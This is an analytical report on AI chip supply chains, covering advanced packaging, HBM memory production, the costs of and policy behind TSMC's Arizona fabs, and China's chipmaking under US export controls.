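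Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Intel said in July 2026 that the latest version, EMIB-T, was meeting its yield targets and that the company was preparing for larger volumes in 2027. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, hinted in October that TSMC would help customers if Intel couldn't deliver, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Intel has not yet shown that it can package millions of accelerators for other companies.

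### Where high-bandwidth memory comes from

HBM production also has a wafer stage and a packaging stage. A fab makes wafers of DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory, and a packaging line then stacks the DRAM dies on a base die that controls them.

SK Hynix makes its HBM in Icheon and Cheongju, south-east of Seoul. Samsung makes DRAM wafers in Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong and packages HBM further south, in South Chungcheong province. Micron makes its HBM at fabs in Hiroshima, Japan, and Taichung, Taiwan. It is also building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore and a memory fab in Boise, Idaho, where it expects to produce its first wafers in 2027. As of July 2026, no plant in the United States made or packaged HBM.

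SK Hynix is losing its large lead in HBM. Its share of revenue fell from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 50% in the second, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33% and Micron's fell from 21% to 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The second-quarter shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Even so, HBM became more concentrated geographically, since the two Korean companies' combined share rose from 79% to about 83%.

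Samsung may have taken the lead in HBM sales in the third quarter. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). SK Hynix had trouble getting customers to approve HBM4, the newest generation, and moved some capacity to ordinary memory. But Bernstein inferred these sales from exports from the provinces where each company has its plants. Exports from SK Hynix's provinces nearly doubled between August and September, so the result depends heavily on when shipments left. The method also misses any memory sent to Amkor's plants inside South Korea.

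The same export data suggest that accelerator packaging is spreading beyond Taiwan. Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September, and Bernstein thinks much of it came from SK Hynix. HBM is rarely used except in packages with logic dies, so Intel's plant in Penang is a plausible destination. Some of the memory could be passing through Malaysia for testing or storage, and a single month is weak evidence of a lasting change.

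### Why packaging stayed near the fabs

Locating packaging near a fab makes faults easier to trace. When a finished package fails, the cause may be a logic die, a memory stack, the interposer or the bonding. Engineers must compare the fab's records with the packaging line's and often cut the failed part open. In Taiwan, a fab engineer can be at the packaging plant within hours. This speed matters most with a new product, when yields are low and more packages are lost each week that a fault goes unfixed.

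There is little direct evidence on how much this proximity is worth. In KJZZ's *Semiconductor growth like Amkor expansion is 'transformative' for Phoenix, expert says* (2026), Kyle Squires, the dean of engineering at Arizona State University, compares chip plants to car factories, which attract suppliers to their area. His university trains engineers for the local plants and benefits from their growth. His comparison is also about suppliers following a large plant, and doesn't show that packaging has to be near a fab.

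Several existing arrangements suggest that distance is manageable. Intel packages chips in New Mexico that it makes in other states. TSMC already combines memory from South Korea with dies from Arizona. Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 GPUs intended for China, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Proximity seems to be an advantage when a product is new, but much less important once production is stable.

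CoWoS also stayed with TSMC because interposers are made on wafers. TSMC could make them on its older lines, while traditional packaging companies had no fabs for this. This explains why a chipmaker does the packaging, but not why it does it in Taiwan. The work can also be divided between companies. In October 2026, the US chipmaker GlobalFoundries agreed to make CoWoS-S interposers for TSMC in Malta, New York. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* notes that the two companies will have to align their design rules and qualification procedures closely.

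Low margins explain why the United States had so little packaging to begin with. Older kinds of packaging are labour-intensive and earn little, so US chip companies began moving the work to Asia in the 1960s. Amkor's gross margin was about 15% in 2024, compared with 56% at TSMC. Low margins are a much weaker explanation for CoWoS, which is so scarce that TSMC is reportedly considering raising its price by 10% to 20%. But they still affect who can afford to build packaging plants. Amkor's Arizona campus will cost about $12 billion, nearly twice the company's 2024 revenue, which helps explain why it wanted money from Nvidia in advance.

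Chips made in Arizona return to Taiwan probably mainly because there are still too few of them to justify a local packaging plant. Such a plant has a high fixed cost, and while the Arizona fabs produce little, TSMC can package their dies more cheaply on its existing lines in Taiwan. UDN reports that TSMC will open its own Arizona packaging plant only after three more fabs there have reached volume production. TSMC faces Krugman's choice between one plant and two, in which a firm weighs the fixed cost of a second plant against the cost of transport, which is very low for chips.

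Tariffs could make packaging in Arizona worthwhile, and they give companies a far stronger reason to do it than freight costs do. Before Amkor added a second phase in September 2026, its Arizona budget was $7 billion, or $1.4 billion a year over five years. Packaging a million accelerators a year there would save about $20 million in freight. A 15% tariff on the same accelerators, at a declared value of $10,000 each, would come to $1.5 billion a year, slightly more than the yearly cost of the plant. The actual tariff saving would be smaller, because the memory would still have to come from Asia and might incur its own tariff.

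### When packaging will start in the United States

Intel already packages its own chips in New Mexico. The other large projects will open over about two years, and they cover different steps.

| Company and site | Work | Planned start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona, phase 1 | Packaging and testing | Early 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | Silicon interposers for CoWoS-S | First half of 2028 |
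| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Before 2029 |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM stacking and testing | Third quarter of 2029 |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona, phase 2 | Packaging and testing | After construction ends, by late 2029 |

Amkor expects to finish its first Arizona building in mid-2027 and spend the following months equipping it. In September 2026 it announced that customers had already asked for more cleanroom space than the 33,000 square metres in phase 1. Phase 2 will add another 60,000.

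On 16 June 2026, TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. They did not disclose volumes or prices, or say which packaging processes the agreement covers.

Whether Amkor can package a complete accelerator in 2028 depends on how it and TSMC divide the work. UDN reports that Amkor will handle Apple's InFO packages, and that Amkor and SPIL will build lines for the "on substrate" half of CoWoS. TSMC would do the "chip on wafer" half itself. In that case, Arizona's Nvidia dies would still need to go to Taiwan until TSMC's own plant opened. But a preliminary agreement between TSMC and Amkor in October 2024 named CoWoS as well as InFO, and Amkor has packaged Nvidia GPUs before. Nvidia's advance payment also makes more sense if Amkor does the whole job. Amkor therefore seems likely to package some accelerators from start to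 finish in 2028, but probably not most of Nvidia's Arizona production.

TSMC's date for advanced packaging in Arizona is better read as a target than a forecast. Kevin Zhang, a senior executive, said in April 2026 that the company aimed to have CoWoS and 3D stacking there by the end of 2028, and UDN reported that construction of the packaging plant had begun. Six months later, according to NOWnews, Wei said that TSMC was still assessing packaging capacity in the United States and discussing specifications with customers. Construction may therefore be going ahead before TSMC has decided on the plant's equipment and volume.

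Older accounts give a start date of 2028 for SK Hynix as well. The company planned to start production in the second half of that year when it announced the project in 2024, according to Purdue University's *SK hynix announces semiconductor advanced packaging investment in Purdue Research Park*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to start HBM4E production in Indiana in 2029* reports that its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, gave a date of the third quarter of 2029 at the groundbreaking in August 2026. The cleanroom should be ready by October 2028, and the company then needs most of a year to install and qualify its equipment. Kwak expects capacity to eventually reach several hundred thousand wafers a year.

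Packaging takes about eight weeks, so an accelerator with US-made logic dies, US packaging and memory stacked in Indiana could go on sale around the end of 2029 at the earliest. It would still depend on Asian suppliers. The DRAM wafers for Indiana will come from South Korea, and Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix breaks ground on the first HBM plant in the US* reports that the base dies could come from South Korea, Taiwan or the United States. GlobalFoundries' interposers are for CoWoS-S, so they would not fit a package like Blackwell's, which uses CoWoS-L.

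### Which input is scarcest

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis disagree about what limits the supply of AI chips. Epoch argues that packaging and memory were the limits in 2025, because the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the supply of each but only about 12% of advanced logic. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that 3 nm logic and memory had become the main limits and that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing.

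The two groups disagree partly because they count different wafers. Epoch estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers on processes from 5 nm to 3 nm for chips sold in 2025, and that about 400,000 of them, or 12%, were used for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues look only at 3 nm, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving their accelerators to it. They expect AI chips, including the processors and network chips in AI servers, to take just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch's 12% could therefore be right for 2025 but a poor guide to how many spare wafers a chip designer could find in 2026.

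Epoch's figures also don't establish a packaging bottleneck on their own. CoWoS has few uses outside AI and similar computing, so AI designers would buy nearly all the output even if TSMC had idle lines. A high share does show that AI companies can't get more by outbidding phone makers, but showing a shortage also requires evidence such as rising prices or unfilled orders.

Chipmakers could still shift some logic capacity from phones to AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3 nm smartphone wafers to AI in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs, if memory and packaging were available. TSMC cannot quickly add new 3 nm lines because it lacks finished cleanrooms for them.

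Memory makers face a similar choice between HBM and ordinary memory. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, and the ratio is approaching four with HBM4. Ordinary memory has risen so much in price that it now earns about as much as HBM or more, which removes the usual reason to switch production to HBM. Newer accelerators also need more memory; each Rubin chip uses 50% more than a Blackwell chip.

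Events later in 2026 supported SemiAnalysis's prediction about logic. Wei said in October that TSMC would build another 3 nm fab in Tainan, to start production in the first half of 2028, although the company usually stops expanding a process once it has reached the planned capacity. The prediction about packaging was premature. Chen found in September that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply, and Wei said a month later that CoWoS supply still lagged behind demand despite large yearly increases. Equipment that used to arrive in three to six months can now take as long as eight.

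Packaging will still probably catch up before memory does. TSMC plans to raise CoWoS capacity by at least half in 2027, and customers can turn to Amkor, ASE or Intel for some of the work. New memory fabs take longer to build. Kwak expects the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*, though a memory seller benefits if customers believe this and order early. If Kwak is right, the Arizona packaging plants will make accelerator supply less dependent on Taiwan but will not increase it much, because there will not be enough memory for the extra packages.

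## Arizona: what it takes to move leading-edge fabrication

In late 2026, TSMC had one fab in production in Arizona, was installing machines in a second, and had announced about ten more plants. A wafer costs more to make there than in Taiwan, and chips are so cheap to ship that being near US customers saves almost nothing. The project therefore depends on subsidies, tariffs and customers who want a second source of chips.

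### From one fab to a $265 billion pledge

TSMC announced the project in May 2020 as a single fab in Phoenix that would cost $12 billion and produce 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm from 2024. By April 2024 it had raised its pledge to $65 billion and three fabs. In March 2025 it added three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, for a total of $165 billion. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion. TSMC's project page confirms the new total of $265 billion.

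The first fab, which TSMC had upgraded to 4 nm, started high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, close to its original date. In 2023 the company had postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who could install the machines. The second fab's schedule has changed more. TSMC first planned to open it in 2026, then in 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 it settled on the second half of 2027 because US customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan.

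The third fab will make 2 nm chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab's equipment will start arriving in September 2027. The second fab needs up to a year to go from the first equipment deliveries to production. At that pace, the third could start production in the second half of 2028, though Taiwan's limits on moving new processes abroad might delay it.

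The table combines Chen's dates with the site list in Tom's Hardware and TSMC's October 2026 update.

| Arizona plant | Process | Status in late 2026 | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | Operating, with capacity due to grow 1.8-fold during 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm, A16 | Under construction | Perhaps second half of 2028 |
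| Fab 4 | 2 nm, A16 | Early construction | No firm date |
| Fabs 5 and 6 | 2 nm or newer | Planned | No firm date |
| Four or more further plants | 2 nm or newer, and packaging | Announced in July 2026 | No firm date |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs and two packaging plants. The state's count of fabs is probably too high, because Wei confirmed that his "four or more" additional plants included packaging.

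Wei also said that TSMC had a plan for the money but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market. The company's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. At that rate, $265 billion equals more than four years of its total capital spending, most of which is still in Taiwan.

### Weber's least-cost site

The German economist Alfred Weber asked in *Theory of the Location of Industries* (1909) where a factory would have the lowest costs, starting with transport. A steel mill uses several tonnes of coal and ore for each tonne of steel, so it should be near the mines. Beer is mostly water, which is available almost everywhere, so a brewery saves on freight by being near its customers. Weber then considered differences in wages. A factory should leave the site with the lowest transport costs if it would save more on labour elsewhere than it would spend on extra freight.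 The same reasoning applies to other local costs, such as electricity.

For a fab at site i, the cost of a wafer is

C_i = T_i + L_i + O_i

where T is transport, L is labour and O is all other local costs, including buildings, machines and power. Subsidies, tariffs and risk add three more terms:

C_i = T_i + L_i + O_i − S_i + D_i + p_i × H_i

S is the subsidy per wafer and D is the import duty. The last term is the expected cost of disruption, where p is the chance that the site stops production in a given year and H is the resulting loss per wafer.

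Wafers are so valuable that freight hardly matters in deciding where to build a fab. Weber's rule would put the fab next to its chemical suppliers, because the chemicals and gases used to make a wafer weigh many times more than the wafer itself. But flying a wafer across the Pacific costs only about $3. Even if it also needed 100 kg of imported chemicals, at an assumed $0.50 per kg by sea, total freight would be about 0.3% of the value of a $20,000 wafer.

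**Labour.** TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs at its first three Arizona fabs. If each job costs $150,000 a year and each fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, labour costs $1,250 per wafer. If Taiwanese staff cost half as much, Arizona labour adds around $600 per wafer, which is far more than the freight but only 3% of the wafer's price.

The **disruption** term is much larger for TSMC's customers than for TSMC. If there is a 1% chance each year that Taiwan's fabs stop for a whole year, TSMC's expected loss is 1% of its sales, or $200 per wafer. Nvidia can make about 12 accelerators from that wafer. If each sells for $30,000, Nvidia's expected loss of sales is around $3,600 per wafer. A customer may therefore want a fab in Arizona that TSMC would not build for its own benefit. But as long as Arizona's dies go to Taiwan for packaging, the fab gives Nvidia little protection against a disruption there.

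### How much more a wafer costs in Arizona

The best-known estimate is that a US fab costs 30% more than a Taiwanese one. It comes from a 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association and covers construction, equipment and ten years of operation, though people often quote it as a gap in operating costs. It also includes government incentives, which explained 40% to 70% of the gap between the United States and its competitors. The association was lobbying for US subsidies at the time, so it had an interest in a high estimate.

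The research firm TechInsights published a much lower estimate in March 2025. It found that processing a wafer cost less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan, mainly because machines account for over two-thirds of the cost and their prices are similar everywhere. This is plausible for a full fab, but a half-empty one would have a higher cost per wafer because the cost of its machines is spread over fewer wafers.

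Patel and colleagues are less optimistic and report that some costs are many times higher in Arizona. One reason is that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no plants there, so the fab still relies on Asia for materials and engineering support. TSMC also had to adapt how it builds. It prefers to hire contractors separately for each part of a fab rather than one firm for the whole plant, and it brought three of its Taiwanese contractors to Arizona to work alongside two US ones.

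TSMC publishes only the effect of its overseas fabs on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. In July 2025, it reported that they had lowered the margin by slightly more than one percentage point, mainly because of Arizona. By October 2026, it expected them to lower the margin by nearly two points that year and by three to four points in the next several years, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

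A two-point loss in TSMC's gross margin implies a much larger cost gap between its overseas and Taiwanese fabs, because the margin is an average over all its fabs and most of them are in Taiwan. The gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 68.4% without the overseas loss. At a 68.4% margin, a wafer from Taiwan that sells for $20,000 costs roughly $6,300 to make. If the same wafer cost 30% more to make in Arizona and sold for the same price, its margin would be 9.5 points lower. The new overseas fabs would then have to bring in about a fifth of TSMC's revenue to lower the average by two points.

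They almost certainly bring in much less. If their share is 5%, their margin must be 40 points below Taiwan's, and their wafers must cost more than twice as much to make as Taiwan's. Start-up costs probably explain much of this, so a 30% gap could still be right for Arizona once its fabs are full. TSMC's forecast suggests that full fabs are years away, because new ones will keep starting up.

### What would close a 30% gap

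Most US support for fabs comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provides grants and a tax credit. President Biden announced a grant to TSMC of up to $6.6 billion, about 10% of the $65 billion the company had then pledged to invest (*Statement from President Joe Biden on Final CHIPS Award for TSMC*, 2024). The tax credit, which is worth more, returned 25% of eligible investment until the end of 2025 and has returned 35% since, according to *台積電美國廠獲利爆發 前三季大賺539億、年增逾10倍*, a report on TSMC's accounts by UDN (聯合新聞網).

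Suppose a wafer costs $6,300 to make in Taiwan and 30% more, about $8,200, in Arizona. The gap is $1,900. Assume that $4,900 of the Arizona cost is depreciation, the yearly write-off of buildings and machines, and that all of them qualify for the credit. A credit of c reduces depreciation by the same proportion, so it closes the gap if

c × $4,900 = $1,900

which gives a credit of 39%. The current 35% credit closes about nine-tenths of the gap, whereas the old 25% credit would have closed less than two-thirds. The grant could cover the rest for the first fabs. If wafers cost twice as much in Arizona, as they may during start-up, neither would be nearly enough.

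A tariff could also close the gap. On a Taiwanese wafer priced at $20,000, a 9.5% duty adds $1,900, which is enough without any subsidy. With the 35% credit in place, a 1% duty is enough. But this works only if Arizona's chips escape the duty. As long as they are packaged in Taiwan, customs could charge them the same duty on their return, and the Arizona fab would gain nothing.

The subsidies also come with conditions. TSMC's subsidy contracts include construction schedules, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電美國新廠續賺 前三季獲利539.86億元創高*. The tax credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. Much of the July pledge could miss that deadline unless Congress extends it.

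TSMC received NT$167.6 billion in subsidies from the United States, Japan, Germany and China in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. UA.News' *TSMC receives a record $5.1 billion in subsidies* reports that nearly all of it arrived in the third quarter. TSMC does not break down the total by country, but Arizona is by far its largest overseas project and probably received most of the money.

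### Yields, profits and share of output

Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC Arizona, said in October 2024 that early yields in Phoenix were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons to treat this comparison with caution. Taiwan had been making 4 nm chips for over two years, so Arizona received a process with most of its faults fixed. Arizona also started with small dies of around 100 mm² for AMD and Apple, while Tainan was making Nvidia dies of nearly 800 mm². A single defect ruins a die, so large dies have lower yields even if the fab is equally good.

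Cassidy's figure is a company claim about a favourable period, and nobody outside TSMC has checked it. It is still good evidence that workers in Arizona can run the process well. TSMC has not published a yield for the Blackwell dies it now makes there.

The evidence on profits is better because they appear in TSMC's accounts. TSMC Arizona earned NT$54 billion (about $1.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than 11 times as much as a year earlier. Earnings were fairly steady, at NT$17–19 billion a quarter. They were less steady in 2025, when TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that profit fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter to NT$41 million in the third. Patel and colleagues link the fall to a failure at a plant run by Linde, a gas supplier, which sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers. In Taiwan, TSMC uses in-house gas systems.

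The Arizona subsidiary's 2026 profits may not contradict TSMC's warnings about its margin, because a subsidiary's profit depends partly on the prices it charges within the group. Tax credits also reduce the recorded cost of its machines. The accounts show that the Arizona business no longer loses money, but they are a poor guide to whether it would be profitable without subsidies.

Arizona is still a small part of TSMC, earning about 2.4% of the group's net profit in the second and third quarters of 2026. TSMC does not publish the fab's output. At the 20,000 wafers a month planned in 2020, Arizona would have 1.4% of the company's total capacity, and at 1.8 times that it would have 2.5%. Its share of leading-edge production is higher. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, 20,000 wafers a month would be about 8% of TSMC's output at 5 nm and 3 nm.

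That share should grow. TSMC said in April 2025 that Arizona would eventually have around 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below. In January 2026 its managers spoke only of a significant share and said Taiwan would remain the main base, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

### Kumamoto, Dresden and Taylor

TSMC's other new overseas fabs mostly make chips with older technology. Neither the first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, nor the one in Dresden, Germany, produces AI accelerators. The Kumamoto fab started production in late 2024 and makes 28 nm and 22 nm chips, including image sensors for Sony. It earned NT$2.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of NT$6.2 billion in the same period of 2025. The Dresden fab will make chips for cars and industry from 2027.

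Kumamoto's second fab could change this. TSMC first planned it for chips of roughly the 7 nm generation, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that construction had stalled. TSMC now intends to make 3 nm chips there from 2028. Japan offered up to about ¥1.2 trillion (roughly $8 billion) in subsidies for the two Kumamoto fabs. Germany is paying about half the cost of the Dresden fab, a much larger share than the US grant covers in Arizona.

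Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, shows that a subsidy isn't enough without customers. The company announced the fab in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. Samsung won a US grant of up to $4.7 billion but delayed installing machines because it had too few orders. The project revived after Tesla agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips through 2033. Samsung then aimed to start 2 nm production in 2026, two years after the planned opening. TSMC also ran into delays in Arizona, but it already had Apple, AMD and Nvidia as customers.

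### Subsidies, trade pressure or demand

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab two years before the CHIPS Act passed, so the law cannot explain why the company first chose the state. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that the company built the fab "at the urging of the U.S. government", and predicted that the wider US effort would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". TSMC did expect subsidies, though, and the law probably mattered most for the second and third fabs. The company announced the second four months after the law passed, and the third on the day the government offered it a grant under the law.

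Trade pressure is a better explanation for the $100 billion that TSMC added in March 2025. President Trump had threatened heavy tariffs on Taiwanese chips, and there was no comparable new grant. In January 2026, Taiwan and the United States agreed on a trade deal that includes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes the July 2026 pledge as a result of this deal. In the same statement, Wei thanks the administration but gives customer demand as the reason. Both have an interest in their version, because the government wants credit for its policy and TSMC does not want shareholders or Taiwanese voters to think it gave in to pressure.

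The threat of tariffs has so far mattered more than the tariffs themselves. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* reported on 26 November 2026 that the United States had still not announced its planned semiconductor tariffs under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. In September, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had said that a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

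Other US tariffs have little effect on leading-edge chips:

- **Forced labour:** Since July 2026, Taiwan has faced a 10% tariff under an investigation into goods made with forced labour. Analysts quoted in TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) expected little effect on advanced chips.
- **Excess capacity:** A second investigation proposes a 15% rate for Taiwan, which can become final only after public comments, hearings and other legal steps in January 2027. 聯合新聞網's *美232半導體關稅？* explains that chips and computer equipment, over 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, come under the separate Section 232 process.
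- **Polysilicon:** A 15% tariff on this raw material for silicon wafers takes effect on 4 December 2026. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, reports that chip companies with US investments can obtain exemptions.

The January deal gives TSMC a reason to keep announcing fabs. While a Taiwanese company is building a US fab, it can import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of any Section 232 chip tariff. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A planned fab of 20,000 wafers a month would exempt 50,000 imported wafers a month during construction, but only 30,000 afterwards. TSMC can therefore avoid much of the tariff while still making most of its chips in Taiwan.

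Demand best explains the pace of TSMC's expansion in Arizona. TSMC brought the second fab forward at its customers' request, and in 2026 its fabs worldwide could not make enough chips to meet demand. But demand alone doesn't explain the location, because US customers already buy chips from Taiwan and shipping them costs little. In January 2026, Wei said that overseas fabs need customers who value some geographic flexibility and "a necessary level of government support", according to SemiWiki. Taiwan's power supply may also push TSMC abroad, since the company's managers said that month that it was their first concern.

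Without government pressure, TSMC would probably have built most of the Arizona capacity in Taiwan. Without the AI boom, it would probably have built the Arizona fabs much more slowly, as Samsung did in Texas. Government pressure and the AI boom are now leading TSMC to look beyond Arizona. In October 2026, Wei confirmed that the company was considering Texas and discussing a role in Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* reports that Wei insists TSMC must run the fab, although Musk had said a week earlier that his own companies would.

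## China: a separate supply chain under export controls

Chinese companies design their own AI chips, but export controls stop them from buying the best chipmaking machines, foundry services and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's output that year. Huawei's scarcest input is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Electricity is much easier to get, and China is building large data centres in Inner Mongolia and other inland regions.

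### What the controls deny

In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive US technology. A year later it extended the restriction to foreign fabs that use US tools, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to all of China. Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023.

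| Input | What Chinese companies can't buy | What they have obtained anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV machines and the best deep-ultraviolet machines | Older deep-ultraviolet machines, which ASML still sells to China |
| Foundry services | AI chips made on TSMC's advanced processes | About $500 million of 7 nm wafers, which Huawei bought from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo |
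| HBM | Foreign HBM, under rules announced in December 2024 | A stockpile of about 13 million stacks from before the rules, and smuggled memory |
| Accelerators | Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips | Some older Nvidia chips under licence, smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad |

The figures for wafers and memory are from Epoch AI. Heffernan writes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales, including services, to come from China.

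### How many chips Nvidia has sold

The United States loosened its export controls on accelerators in January 2026. It had presumed it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation, but now reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States or reduce supply to US customers. Sellers must screen buyers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The chips therefore pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

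US officials approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. No chips shipped at first because the two governments' rules conflicted. Tom's Hardware reported that the United States required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

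Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That was 2.2% of its total data-centre revenue for the quarter, which *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) gives as $107.6 billion. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the sales amount to just under 100,000 chips. This fits a Reuters report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

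On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and expected no more. It gave no reason, but Beijing's import limits are a likely cause. That month, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. They would be worth about $15 billion at the same assumed price, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them in the quarter's sales.

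The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the H200s in Hong Kong add up to about 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or two-thirds of the computing capacity that Huawei will produce in 2026. Part of China's shortage results from Beijing's own choice.

The United States has also moved against Chinese companies' use of rented chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November as a ban on advanced US chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes it only as closer scrutiny and limits on such sales.

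### SMIC, CXMT and the packaging companies

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, makes the logic dies for Huawei's newest accelerators. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the country's largest DRAM maker and its main hope for a domestic supply of HBM.

| Work | Company | Main cities |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC | Shanghai for the most advanced lines; also Beijing, Shenzhen and Tianjin |
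| Logic | Fabs linked to Huawei | Shenzhen |
| Memory | CXMT | Hefei, Beijing |
| Memory | XMC | Wuhan |
| Memory, possible HBM suppliers by 2030 | JHICC, SwaySure | Jinjiang, Shenzhen |
| Packaging | JCET | Jiangyin |
| Packaging | Tongfu | Nantong |
| Packaging | Huatian | Tianshui |

Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that three more fabs for Huawei's chips were under construction. Outsiders often can't tell who owns Huawei-linked fabs, which makes their output harder to estimate than SMIC's.

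The advantages of clustering that Marshall described apply here too. Jiangyin and Nantong are within about 150 km of Shanghai, so engineers can travel between SMIC's most advanced fabs and two of the packaging companies in a morning. Hefei's memory industry is more a result of policy, because the city government provided much of CXMT's early capital.

Packaging is the strongest part of China's supply chain. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to China for decades, and US controls cover few of the machines that bond dies together. Huawei plans to use this advantage to stack logic dies, but the first Ascend chip with stacked logic is not due until 2030.

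### Finer lines from older machines

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest features with deep-ultraviolet light. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

w = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes the width of the cone of light that the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 for a repeating pattern. The best deep-ultraviolet machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.28, w is 40 nm, so lines and the gaps between them repeat every 80 nm. The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats about every 40 nm, which an EUV machine can print in one exposure.

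**Multiple patterning** gets round this limit. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the first. If the gaps are 20 nm wide, an error of 4 nm makes one of them a fifth narrower.

Another version avoids this alignment problem. The fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two finer lines in its place. Repeating the process gives four. The fab still needs more exposures to cut the lines to length.

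A layer that needs four exposures occupies a lithography machine about four times as long as a layer that needs one, so the fab needs more machines for the same output. The extra etching and coating also create more chances for defects.

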